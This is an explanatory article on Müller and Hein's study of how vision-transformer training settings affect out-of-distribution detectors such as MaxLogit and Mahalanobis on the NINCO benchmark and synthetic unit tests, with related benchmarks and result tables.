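# Müller and Hein on training vision transformers for out-of-distribution detection

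## What did Müller and Hein test, and how?

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. A classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object will give a photograph of anything else one of those 1,000 labels, often with high confidence. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on, and in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of them. OOD detection distinguishes the two, so that a system can call in a person, switch to a safe state or give no answer instead of acting on a meaningless label.

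Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a single score for each image from an existing classifier without retraining it. ID images should score high and OOD images low, and the operator rejects any image that scores below a threshold. Researchers conventionally set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that also pass. Lower is better, and a detector with random scores would have an FPR of 95%.

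In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024), Müller and Hein, both of the University of Tübingen, examined how a classifier's training affects post-hoc detectors. They presented the paper at a workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference. They compared ten post-hoc detectors on 296 published models and trained no models themselves. All the models are vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut a picture into square patches and use attention layers to let each patch draw on information from the others. The ID task is always ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes.

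### What prompted the study

Two benchmarks from 2023 had found that ViTs could be unusually good OOD detectors but had not established why. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 ImageNet-1k classifiers. They took their OOD images from ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, after removing the ImageNet-1k classes and closely related ones. For each classifier, they ranked the remaining classes by difficulty and used them to build eleven test levels. Some ViTs beat every other architecture, but others did not, even with a similar amount of training data. Galil and colleagues attributed the difference to an "unidentified ingredient" in the successful ones.

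Galil and colleagues tested only detectors that use a model's outputs, meaning the predicted class probabilities, the raw class scores behind them (the logits), and some refinements of these. They did not test detectors that use the features, which are the vector of numbers entering the classifier's last layer. The best known of these is the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class. Müller and Hein suppose that it was left out because of the computation needed to run the whole ImageNet training set through every model. Galil and colleagues mention Mahalanobis distance as an option but give no reason for omitting it.

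Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein tested this in *In or Out?* (2023), which compared 26 ImageNet-1k classifiers. The best combination was Mahalanobis with a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet-1k. Its FPR on their new test set was 27.5% with input images 384 pixels wide and 31.9% with images 224 pixels wide. The standard baseline, which uses the probability of the model's most likely class, gave 51.9% and 58.0% for the same two networks. *ViM* (2022) had already found that Mahalanobis and its own new ViM detector were the two best methods for an ImageNet-21k ViT.

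In the same comparison, a ViT of the same size and input resolution, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k but with a different recipe called DeiT III, had a Mahalanobis FPR of 53.9%. Neither the architecture nor the pretraining dataset can explain a gap that large. But the two models differ in many training choices at once, and comparing ready-made models can't show which of those choices matter. Finding out requires many models that differ in known ways.

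### The 296 models

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained ViTs under a systematic grid of settings to learn how data, regularisation and computing budget trade off in accuracy. They released more than 50,000 models. Müller and Hein took 222 of them, all "base" size, with about 86 million parameters and images of 224 by 224 pixels as input. The B/16 variant cuts an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and B/32 cuts it into 49 patches of 32 by 32.

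| Setting | Values in the grid | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | The labelled images of the first training stage |
| Patch size | 16 or 32 pixels | How finely the model divides the image |
| Weight decay | 0.03 or 0.1 | How strongly pretraining pulls the weights towards zero |
| Dropout and stochastic depth | Both off, or both at 0.1 | Random removal of activations and layers during pretraining |
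| Augmentation | Seven levels, from none to strong | Random distortion and blending of the pretraining images |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | 0.01 or 0.03 | The step size of the second training stage |

Müller and Hein fine-tuned every model on ImageNet-1k for 20,000 steps, including those pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. The full grid would contain 224 models. Their detailed results for B/16 with ImageNet-21k cover 27 of the 28 possible pretraining runs, each at two learning rates. The missing run, with dropout, low weight decay and no augmentation, would explain why two models are missing from the full grid.

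This pool is especially useful because it contains pairs of models that differ in a single setting. The comparison between pretraining collections is less clean. Every model in Müller and Hein's grid trained for 300 epochs, or passes through its data, and ImageNet-21k is roughly ten times larger than ImageNet-1k, so a model pretrained on it had about ten times as much training as well as more varied images. Steiner and colleagues had also made 30-epoch versions on ImageNet-21k to keep the amount of computation constant, but these are not in the pool.

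Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) produced the remaining models for *Model soups*. They started from one ViT pretrained with CLIP, a method that trains on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs get similar representations. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k 72 times, each time with a randomly chosen learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, augmentation and label smoothing (a softening of the target labels). Then they averaged the models' weights into "soups". A uniform soup averages all the models. For a greedy soup, they sorted the models by accuracy on held-out images and added them one at a time, keeping each only if the accuracy of the average did not fall. A soup takes no more compute to run than a single model, and the greedy soup reached 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, against 80.4% for the best individual model. Müller and Hein evaluated the 72 individual models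 and the two soups, which brings the total from 222 to 296.

Müller and Hein describe the CLIP models as B/32 in the main text but as B/16 in an appendix table. The table is almost certainly wrong, because Wortsman and colleagues ran their 72-model search with B/32. The fair comparison is then with the supervised B/32 models, but most of Müller and Hein's plots show only the supervised B/16 models. They do report the same trends for both patch sizes. The CLIP models also all come from a single pretraining run, so researchers can use them to study the effects of fine-tuning a CLIP model, but not how to pretrain one.

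### NINCO and the unit tests

A test of OOD detection needs images that are actually OOD, but before 2023 many test sets for ImageNet-1k also contained ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the commonly used sets, counting an image as ID if any object from the 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background. They found that 59.5% of the images in Places were ID, as were 57.0% in Species and 38.2% in the set that Galil and colleagues had built. Some of these images came from categories that overlap with ImageNet-1k classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1k. Others were included by accident, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

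This kind of contamination adds noise and also penalises good models. One supposedly OOD picture shows a flying fox with oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet-1k class. A strong ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence and accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 (an older type of network) misclassified the scene as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct. In the Species set, more than 85% of the apparent false positives of one strong detector contained ID objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from four popular sets, the FPR of Mahalanobis on a ViT fell further than that of the baseline on all four, which showed that contamination had hidden part of its advantage.

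Their replacement is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which contains 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. The three researchers inspected every image and discarded the ambiguous ones. They chose the classes to be varied and difficult. For example, the Galápagos fur seal closely resembles the ImageNet-1k class "sea lion", and the best detector in their evaluation accepted 98% of the fur seal pictures. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels, but none of the California pitcher plants. An FPR of 30% on NINCO therefore typically combines classes that the detector handles almost perfectly with classes that it hardly detects.

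Müller and Hein compute the FPR for each NINCO class separately and then average over the 64 classes, so every class has equal weight regardless of how many images it has. The smallest class, a clam, has 31 images and the largest, a salamander, has 176, so each clam photograph counts for nearly six times as much as each salamander photograph. The average also depends on which classes Bitterwolf and colleagues chose, and they did not choose at random. Bitterwolf and colleagues published cleaned samples of eleven older test sets alongside NINCO, 2,715 images in total, but Müller and Hein did not use them, and all their results on real photographs come from NINCO.

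Another worry is that models pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have trained on labelled pictures of things they should later reject as unfamiliar, since "fur seal" and counterparts of many other NINCO classes are ImageNet-21k classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes than on the rest, and saw no substantial difference. That is reassuring, though they compared ready-made models and the groups of classes were small.

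The other test is meant to be easy. Bitterwolf and colleagues generated 17 sets of 400 synthetic images each, which they call unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code. Some sets consist of plain black, white or grey images, others of random single colours, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, or ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. A broken camera or a blocked lens could produce pictures like some of these. A detector fails a unit test if its FPR on that set is 10% or more, and surprisingly many did. Mahalanobis failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models, and with one convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1k it accepted every black, white and grey image. It passed every test with the two ImageNet-21k ViTs that did best on NINCO, but failed six with each of two DeiT III models pretrained on the same collection. Pretraining on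 ImageNet-21k therefore didn't guarantee a pass, and Müller and Hein could use their pool to look for the training settings that made the difference.

Their plots show the mean FPR over the 17 sets, because many points would have overlapped if they had plotted counts of failed tests. Their detailed tables also give the counts. Detectors with similar mean FPRs can fail different numbers of tests. A detector that accepts everything in two sets and nothing in the other fifteen has a mean FPR of 11.8% and two failures, while one with an FPR of 9% on every set has no failures. The tables also report AUC, the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, which does not depend on a threshold. Müller and Hein draw the same conclusions from AUC.

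### The detectors

Write $h$ for the feature vector of an image. The last layer of the classifier turns it into one logit per class, $o = W^\top h + b$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, $p_c = e^{o_c} / \sum_k e^{o_k}$. Müller and Hein call a detector logit-based if it uses only the logits or the probabilities, and feature-based if it uses $h$ directly. The two simplest logit-based scores are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which served as the baseline above, and MaxLogit:

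$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c \qquad\qquad s_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_c o_c$$

MaxLogit keeps information that MSP loses through softmax, though the two scores look almost interchangeable. For example, a three-class classifier might give the logits (5, 1, 0) for one image and (10, 6, 5) for another, which are the same logits with 5 added to each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP is about 0.976 for both images, while MaxLogit is 5 for the first and 10 for the second. If OOD images tend to produce low logits for every class, MaxLogit can detect this even when MSP is unchanged.

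The pool includes two more logit-based methods:

- Energy is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, $\log \sum_c e^{o_c}$. It behaves like a smoothed MaxLogit and gives about 5.02 and 10.02 in the example.
- KL-Matching compares the image's probabilities with the average probabilities of each class in the training set, and uses the negative of the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

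The Mahalanobis detector treats the training features of each class as a cloud of points. It computes the centre $\mu_c$ of every cloud and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to all classes, that describes how widely the points scatter around their centres in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest centre, measured in units of that scatter:

$$s_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

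In a two-dimensional example, a class is centred at the origin and its features have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. The features of training images often lie two units from the centre along the first axis but almost never along the second, so the detector treats (0, 2) as much more unusual than (2, 0).

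The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term. It fits one more cloud to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels, with centre $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$s_{\text{RMaha}} = -\min_c\left[(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0)\right]$$

Suppose the overall centre is also at the origin, with overall variances of 16 and 0.25. The classes then differ along the first axis but not the second. The point (2, 0) gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and (0, 2) gets 16 − 16 = 0, so the order reverses. Deviations in directions that do not help to tell classes apart cancel out. This can help detect OOD images close to the ID classes, which the method was intended for, but it may also cause the method to miss an image that is unusual in a way no class is.

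Four other detectors use the features in different ways:

- KNN scales all feature vectors to length one and takes the negative distance to the 1,000th nearest training image.
- Cosine takes the largest cosine similarity between the image's features and a class centre, and so responds to the direction of the feature vector relative to each centre.
- ViM measures the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace of the training features, converts it into one extra logit for "none of these", and uses the negative softmax probability of that logit.
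- ReAct caps unusually large feature values, at a level that would cut 1% of the training activations, and then computes Energy from the capped features.

Müller and Hein focus on MaxLogit, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis, the strongest detectors in their groups, and cover the others in an appendix. ViM and ReAct fall between the groups because they use both features and logits.

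## Which pretraining data and which detector worked best?

On NINCO, ImageNet-21k pretraining with the Mahalanobis detector worked best. Müller and Hein measured an FPR of 28.5% for the best such model, while every detector stayed above about 40% on models pretrained with CLIP or trained only on ImageNet-1k. On the unit tests, however, Mahalanobis accepted most of the synthetic images with many of the ImageNet-21k models, while the simpler MaxLogit rejected nearly all of them.

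### ImageNet-21k

Müller and Hein give exact figures for 54 fine-tuned B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On NINCO, Mahalanobis had a lower FPR than MaxLogit for every model, by 5 to 20 percentage points. Its FPR ranged from 28.5% to 52.3%, with three models below 30%, while MaxLogit's ranged from 43.3% to 61.7%.

The unit tests reverse this order. With MaxLogit, 53 of the 54 models passed all 17 tests, and the highest mean FPR was 2.3%. With Mahalanobis, only 18 models passed every test, 35 failed at least four, and three failed all 17. Whether a model passed with Mahalanobis depended largely on learning rate and weight decay, which the next section covers. The model with the lowest NINCO FPR passed all the unit tests, but another of the three models below 30% on NINCO failed 11.

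Müller and Hein cover the other detectors in an appendix. Energy did as well as MaxLogit on the unit tests, with an FPR of practically zero for every model. MSP and KL-Matching were slightly weaker but stayed below 10% with few exceptions. ViM did best on NINCO among the appendix's feature-based methods. Some models had a ViM FPR below 40% on NINCO, and several of those were also close to 0% on the unit tests, where many others exceeded 20%.

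ReAct may be the safest compromise. It did consistently well on the unit tests, and its FPR on NINCO was 34–37% for models trained with one particular light augmentation and no dropout. On the four B/16 models with those settings, MaxLogit had FPRs of 43–46% and Mahalanobis 29–36%, but Mahalanobis failed at least 13 unit tests on three of the four.

These figures are no longer the best available. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports a NINCO FPR of 16.9% using a revised Mahalanobis detector with EVA02-L, a ViT with about 3.5 times as many parameters. It averages over images instead of classes, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

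### ImageNet-1k only

For models trained only on ImageNet-1k, MaxLogit's performance on NINCO closely followed accuracy (τ = 0.88). Müller and Hein do not define τ, but it usually stands for Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.88 means that the more accurate model was also the better detector in 94% of pairs. The correlation was weaker on the unit tests.

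Mahalanobis had lower FPRs on NINCO than the logit-based detectors, and relative Mahalanobis did slightly better. But Mahalanobis had a unit-test FPR above 65% with many models, including some of the most accurate in the group, and only a few models did well on both NINCO and the unit tests. Switching to another detector helped less than it did with ImageNet-21k, because no detector solved the unit tests for all the models.

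The appendix also says that feature-based methods lose their advantage on NINCO with these models, which seems to contradict the Mahalanobis result. The earlier benchmark by Bitterwolf and colleagues suggests an explanation. It includes three base-size ViTs with 16-pixel patches and 384-pixel images, one for each kind of pretraining. Their FPRs on NINCO were:

| Detector | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k only | CLIP |
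|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| MaxLogit | 37.8% | 67.7% | 64.9% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| KL-Matching | 50.3% | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 57.1% | 53.7% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 69.4% | 56.9% |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| KNN | 62.7% | 73.6% | 61.4% |
| Cosine | 46.0% | 68.7% | 56.6% |
| *Accuracy on ImageNet-1k* | *86.0%* | *81.1%* | *86.2%* |

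With the model trained only on ImageNet-1k, the two Mahalanobis detectors still beat MaxLogit by 8 and 11 points. ViM, Cosine and KNN did worse than MaxLogit, and ReAct was only slightly better. The appendix's remark probably applies to these four, since its plots include methods that aren't in the main text.

### CLIP

With the CLIP models, feature-based detectors such as Mahalanobis and ViM commonly had FPRs above 90%, close to the 95% of a random score. MaxLogit worked best, and Energy and KL-Matching performed similarly. Many models had a MaxLogit FPR of 0% on the unit tests. ReAct was the only feature-based method that worked reasonably well, perhaps because it computes its final score from logits.

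Accuracy did not predict FPR well in this group, and Müller and Hein often found no significant difference in detection between models with fairly different accuracies. The soups had no consistent advantage over the individual models. They were among the better detectors with MaxLogit and ReAct but failed completely with ViM, KNN and Cosine.

Müller and Hein suggest that feature-based detectors did badly with CLIP models because of CLIP's training objective. CLIP compares an image with a caption by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the two vectors but not their length. They hypothesise that this gives the feature space a structure that current feature-based detectors cannot use. They did not test this, and the Cosine detector's poor results complicate it, because that detector also relies on direction and so might be expected to suit CLIP features.

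CLIP pretraining does not always make Mahalanobis fail on NINCO. The CLIP model in the table above had a Mahalanobis FPR of 55.7%, and another in the same benchmark had 52.7%. Both rates were about nine points lower than MaxLogit's on the same network, the opposite of what Müller and Hein found. These two networks have smaller patches, larger input images and a different fine-tuning recipe from the models in the 2024 pool, and any of these could account for the difference. But they were no more reliable on the easy images, and each failed 11 of the 17 unit tests with Mahalanobis. Later studies examined the length of the feature vector as a possible cause.

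### How a detector can pass the hard test and fail the easy one

A detector may fail to reject a grey square, even though the square looks nothing like an ImageNet photograph. The detector only receives features or logits, which the network learned in order to tell its training classes apart, and that training doesn't determine what features or logits a grey square should produce.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make this argument for both families of detector. A feature-based detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and a logit-based detector measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the image belongs to one of the classes. When the researchers trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the dogs' features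 overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A simplified calculation shows how Mahalanobis can accept a blank image. A base-size ViT's feature vector has 768 entries. If ID features were spread around their class centres exactly as the detector assumes, each direction would add 1 on average to the squared distance, so a typical ID image would have a squared distance of about 768 from its class centre. A threshold of about 834 would accept 95% of ID images. Even ordinary ID images are therefore far from their class centre. A blank image that activates few features might land between the classes, where there are no training images, and the detector would still accept it if its squared distance to one of the 1,000 centres was below 834.

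MaxLogit has different weaknesses. A blank image may give the last layer little evidence for any class, so every logit stays low. But a European paper wasp looks much like a bee, which is an ImageNet-1k class. With the ImageNet-21k ViT in the table, MaxLogit accepted 55% of the paper wasps in NINCO, and Mahalanobis accepted 16%. The order varies even among real photographs, though. Mahalanobis accepted 80% of the high heels, and MaxLogit accepted 35%.

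Li and colleagues also measured how much the useful directions in feature space depend on the OOD images. They gave Mahalanobis an unfair advantage by choosing the number of directions that best separated ImageNet-1k from a particular OOD collection. This improved its AUC by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But with one of the ViTs, the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others. Success on NINCO is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on synthetic images, or on any other kind of image that NINCO doesn't contain.

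Accuracy is a poor guide for a similar reason. It measures only how well a model classifies ID images, so two equally accurate models can still represent other images differently. Two of the ImageNet-21k models in the 2024 pool had an accuracy of 84.5% and similar Mahalanobis FPRs on NINCO (31.9% and 33.1%), but their mean FPRs on the unit tests were 0.0% and 58.5%. A much less accurate model, at 79.4%, had a mean FPR of 0.0% on the unit tests but an FPR of 51.1% on NINCO.

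Accuracy predicts detection performance better for some detectors than for others. Across all three kinds of pretraining, MaxLogit's FPR on NINCO fell fairly steadily as accuracy rose. Bitterwolf and colleagues had seen the same with MSP, but the relation disappeared when they used the best detector for each model. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares several families of pretrained models on NINCO and finds that even accuracy gaps of more than 10 points did not reliably bring better detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers and found that detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined once advanced training recipes raised accuracy above the baseline's.

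### Overlap between ImageNet-21k and NINCO

The main objection to the ImageNet-21k result is that the pretraining data overlaps heavily with NINCO's supposedly unknown classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran an ImageNet-21k classifier on each NINCO class and compared its eight most common predictions with the class name. They found a counterpart for 55 of the 64 classes, though some matches are broad, such as "dolphin" for the Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin. The nine classes without a counterpart include cupcakes, fireworks and high heels.

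If exposure to the test classes explained the benefit of pretraining, the benefit should be concentrated in those 55 classes. The benchmark includes seven architectures both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows how many percentage points lower the Mahalanobis FPR was with pretraining:

| Architecture | 9 classes without a counterpart | 55 classes with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
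| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| BiT | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| Swin V2-B | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT III-B, 384 pixels | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT III-B, 224 pixels | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 3.5 | −1.1 |

In six of the seven cases, the benefit was larger on the classes without a counterpart, contrary to the objection. The exception is the plain ViT, the architecture that Müller and Hein studied. Its FPR fell by nine points more on the overlapping classes, so exposure may have helped, but it also fell by 25 points on the classes without a counterpart. The nine-point difference is weak evidence either way, because that group has only nine classes and a single class can shift its average by up to 11 points.

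A model can also fail to reject a class that it learned in pretraining. An ImageNet-21k ViT labelled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and 6% as sea lions. But the benchmark's best detector, which used a ViT with ImageNet-21k pretraining, accepted nearly all of them as in-distribution.

Another experiment partly supports the objection. Li and colleagues trained a small network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. Training on images similar to the test outliers can therefore help, although ImageNet-21k pretraining does not label such images as unknown.

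Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from 655 mislabelled ImageNet-1k validation images that show none of the 1,000 classes. With the best detector for each model, the FPR was 80.2% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k and 69.0–73.3% for three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels. The architectures also differ, so pretraining may account for only part of the gap.

The 2024 comparison cannot determine which property of ImageNet-21k matters, because its differences from ImageNet-1k all occur together in the pool of models. ImageNet-21k has more images, about 20 times as many labels, and counterparts of most NINCO classes, and the models pretrained on it also trained for longer.

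The CLIP results suggest that a large amount of data is not enough. CLIP was trained on far more images than ImageNet-21k contains, and its captions almost certainly covered donuts and seals, but its detectors were worse. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also finds that CLIP's OOD detection depends more on the choice of training data than on its quantity. However, CLIP also has a different training objective, so its poor results don't show which property of ImageNet-21k improved detection.

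Two other models in the benchmark by Bitterwolf and colleagues were trained on ImageNet-12k, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21k, between CLIP pretraining and fine-tuning. For the CLIP model in the first table, this extra stage lowered the FPR of the Cosine detector from 56.6% to 39.3%. This suggests that labelled training on many classes matters more than the quantity of data, but the improvement could also come from the classes that ImageNet-12k shares with NINCO. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to pretrain matched models on ImageNet-21k with the NINCO counterparts removed, and on the same images with fewer, broader labels.

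## Which training settings made the detector reliable?

The weight decay during pretraining and the learning rate during fine-tuning largely determined whether Mahalanobis passed the unit tests with an ImageNet-21k model. The evidence is in an appendix table where Müller and Hein list results for the 27 B/16 pretraining checkpoints, or saved models, at both fine-tuning learning rates.

Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, is either 0.1 ("larger") or 0.03 ("smaller"). The fine-tuning learning rate, or step size, is either 0.03 ("high") or 0.01 ("low"). The checkpoints also differ in dropout and augmentation. Most augmentation levels combine image distortions with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

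### One checkpoint at two learning rates

The checkpoint with the highest pretraining accuracy had the larger weight decay, no dropout and an augmentation level called "medium1", which applies two random distortions per image and mild mixup. Its results were:

| | Before fine-tuning | High rate (0.03) | Low rate (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-1k | – | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Mahalanobis, FPR on NINCO | 41.9% | 34.1% | 31.9% |
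| Mahalanobis, mean FPR on unit tests | 71.5% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis, failed unit tests | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| MaxLogit, FPR on NINCO | – | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| MaxLogit, mean FPR on unit tests | – | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two fine-tuned models started from the same weights and trained for the same 20,000 steps. The low rate was only slightly better on accuracy and NINCO, so an engineer who checked only those might overlook its effect on the synthetic images. At the high rate, Mahalanobis accepted almost half of these images and failed 14 of the 17 tests, while at the low rate it rejected practically all of them. The choice of threshold does not explain this, because the AUC on the unit tests also differed, at 80.7% for the high rate and 99.9% for the low rate.

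MaxLogit rejected the synthetic images with both models, so the features still contained enough information at the high rate to recognise these images as unusual. Mahalanobis distance no longer captured that information.

### The pattern across all 27 checkpoints

The same contrast appears throughout the table. Averaged over the models in each group, the results with Mahalanobis were:

| Weight decay | Fine-tuning rate | Models | Accuracy | FPR on NINCO | FPR on unit tests (range) | Passed all unit tests |
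|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 83.3% | 33.4% | 0.1% (0.0–1.0%) | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 82.7% | 37.9% | 51.7% (27.5–83.1%) | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 83.1% | 36.4% | 24.3% (0.0–57.0%) | 5 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 83.1% | 38.0% | 57.6% (32.1–77.7%) | 0 |

With the larger weight decay and the low rate, all 14 models had a mean unit-test FPR of at most 1%, and only one model failed a test, and just one test. Even the best of the 27 models fine-tuned at the high rate failed six tests. Its mean FPR was 27.5%, so Müller and Hein are slightly wrong to write that the high rate never gives an FPR below 30%.

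Neither the low learning rate nor the larger weight decay was enough alone to make the detector reliable. The larger weight decay made little difference at the high learning rate, and 8 of the 13 models trained with the low learning rate and smaller weight decay had a unit-test FPR above 10%. Average accuracy varied by only 0.6 points across the four groups, so it was almost no help in identifying these failures.

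The low rate helped on the harder photographs in NINCO as well as on the unit tests. It gave a lower Mahalanobis FPR on NINCO for 25 of the 27 checkpoints, with one tie and one result that was 0.4 points worse. The average improvement was 4.5 points with the larger weight decay and 1.6 points with the smaller.

The five models that passed with the smaller weight decay are harder to explain. Three of them used dropout with medium or strong augmentation. At this weight decay and the low rate, dropout reduced the unit-test FPR in five of the six comparisons, in one case from 50.9% to 0.6%, so it may partly substitute for weight decay. But in the sixth, it raised the FPR from 1.0% to 53.2%. The model with the least regularisation (smaller weight decay, no dropout and no augmentation) also passed every test, although it did poorly on NINCO.

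### The recipe

Müller and Hein recommend the following procedure:

1. Pretrain on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay.
2. Among those checkpoints, choose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out pretraining data.
3. Fine-tune it on ImageNet-1k with a small learning rate.
4. Use Mahalanobis as the detector.

The second step relies on a correlation between pretraining accuracy and FPR on NINCO. Müller and Hein report τ = −0.72 among models with the larger weight decay and the low rate, so checkpoints with higher pretraining accuracy usually had a lower FPR. The 14 B/16 models in their table give a weaker correlation of about −0.63. The published value of −0.72 may include the B/32 models, whose individual results are not in the table.

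Pretraining accuracy is more useful for avoiding weak checkpoints than for finding the best one. Among the recipe's 14 checkpoints, the six with the highest pretraining accuracy had FPRs between 28.5% and 31.9% on NINCO, while the other eight ranged from 31.6% to 41.9%. The 28.5% result was the best in the whole table, but it came from the checkpoint with the fifth-highest pretraining accuracy, 49.6%. Choosing by highest pretraining accuracy would select "medium1", which had 50.6% accuracy but only the eighth-best FPR, 31.9%.

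Pretraining accuracy itself depended on how augmentation and dropout combined. For the 14 models that follow the recipe's weight decay and learning rate, the table gives pretraining accuracy first and Mahalanobis FPR on NINCO second:

| Augmentation | No dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.8% / 41.9% | 47.3% / 33.8% |
| light0 | 47.6% / 40.9% | 49.0% / 34.7% |
| light1 | 50.4% / 29.4% | 49.3% / 30.6% |
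| medium1 | 50.6% / 31.9% | 48.2% / 31.6% |
| medium2 | 50.4% / 30.1% | 47.7% / 31.8% |
| strong1 | 49.9% / 30.3% | 47.1% / 36.0% |
| strong2 | 49.6% / 28.5% | 46.9% / 36.0% |

Dropout helped models trained with little or no augmentation and hurt those trained with strong augmentation. Müller and Hein advise against using dropout with strong augmentation and against leaving it out with light or no augmentation. The second part of this advice is too broad, because "light1" without dropout gave the second-best NINCO result of the 14. Müller and Hein also expect the right combination to change with model size.

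The recipe applies to Mahalanobis, not to post-hoc detection in general. With MaxLogit, the high rate gave a lower FPR on NINCO for 20 of the 27 checkpoints. Müller and Hein also found that the better models usually had the smaller weight decay and no dropout. The model with the lowest MaxLogit FPR, 43.3%, failed 15 unit tests when they used it with Mahalanobis. A developer therefore has to choose the detector before the training settings.

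### Why pretraining accuracy is not enough

Steiner and colleagues had recommended a simpler rule for adapting one of their ViTs to a new task, which was to fine-tune the ImageNet-21k checkpoint with the highest pretraining accuracy. Müller and Hein found that this worked relatively well for NINCO but could fail on the unit tests, because it doesn't account for weight decay or the fine-tuning rate.

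The six checkpoints with the highest pretraining accuracy in the table all scored between 50.2% and 50.6%, but their unit-test FPRs differed widely after fine-tuning at the low rate. The three with the larger weight decay had FPRs of 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.5%, while the three with the smaller weight decay had FPRs of 25.4%, 36.1% and 50.9%.

In this pool, both rules select the same "medium1" checkpoint, and choosing its fine-tuning rate by accuracy would also give the low rate. Following Steiner and colleagues' advice would then produce a reliable detector, but only by a narrow margin, because a checkpoint with the smaller weight decay was 0.2 points behind in pretraining accuracy. When fine-tuned at the high rate, that checkpoint reached the same 84.5% accuracy but failed 13 unit tests.

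### Results before fine-tuning

Since ImageNet-21k pretraining worked so well, Müller and Hein also tested whether fine-tuning was necessary. They took each checkpoint before fine-tuning and fitted the Mahalanobis detector to its features for the ImageNet-1k training images. This is possible only with detectors that use features alone, because the checkpoint's logits are for the ImageNet-21k classes.

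Fine-tuning lowered the FPR on NINCO for every checkpoint at both rates, by 2.6 to 53.5 points. Before fine-tuning, the best checkpoint already had an FPR of 38.6%, lower than any detector achieved with the CLIP models or those trained only on ImageNet-1k.

None of the checkpoints was reliable on the unit tests before fine-tuning. Müller and Hein give the checkpoints' FPRs as 40–90%, but the FPRs in their table range from 46.3% to 99.9%. Fine-tuning improved 50 of the 54 results. All four exceptions used the larger weight decay and the high rate, with either no augmentation or the lightest level. The largest increase in FPR was from 59.2% to 75.7%. The same four checkpoints had FPRs of at most 1.0% after fine-tuning at the low rate.

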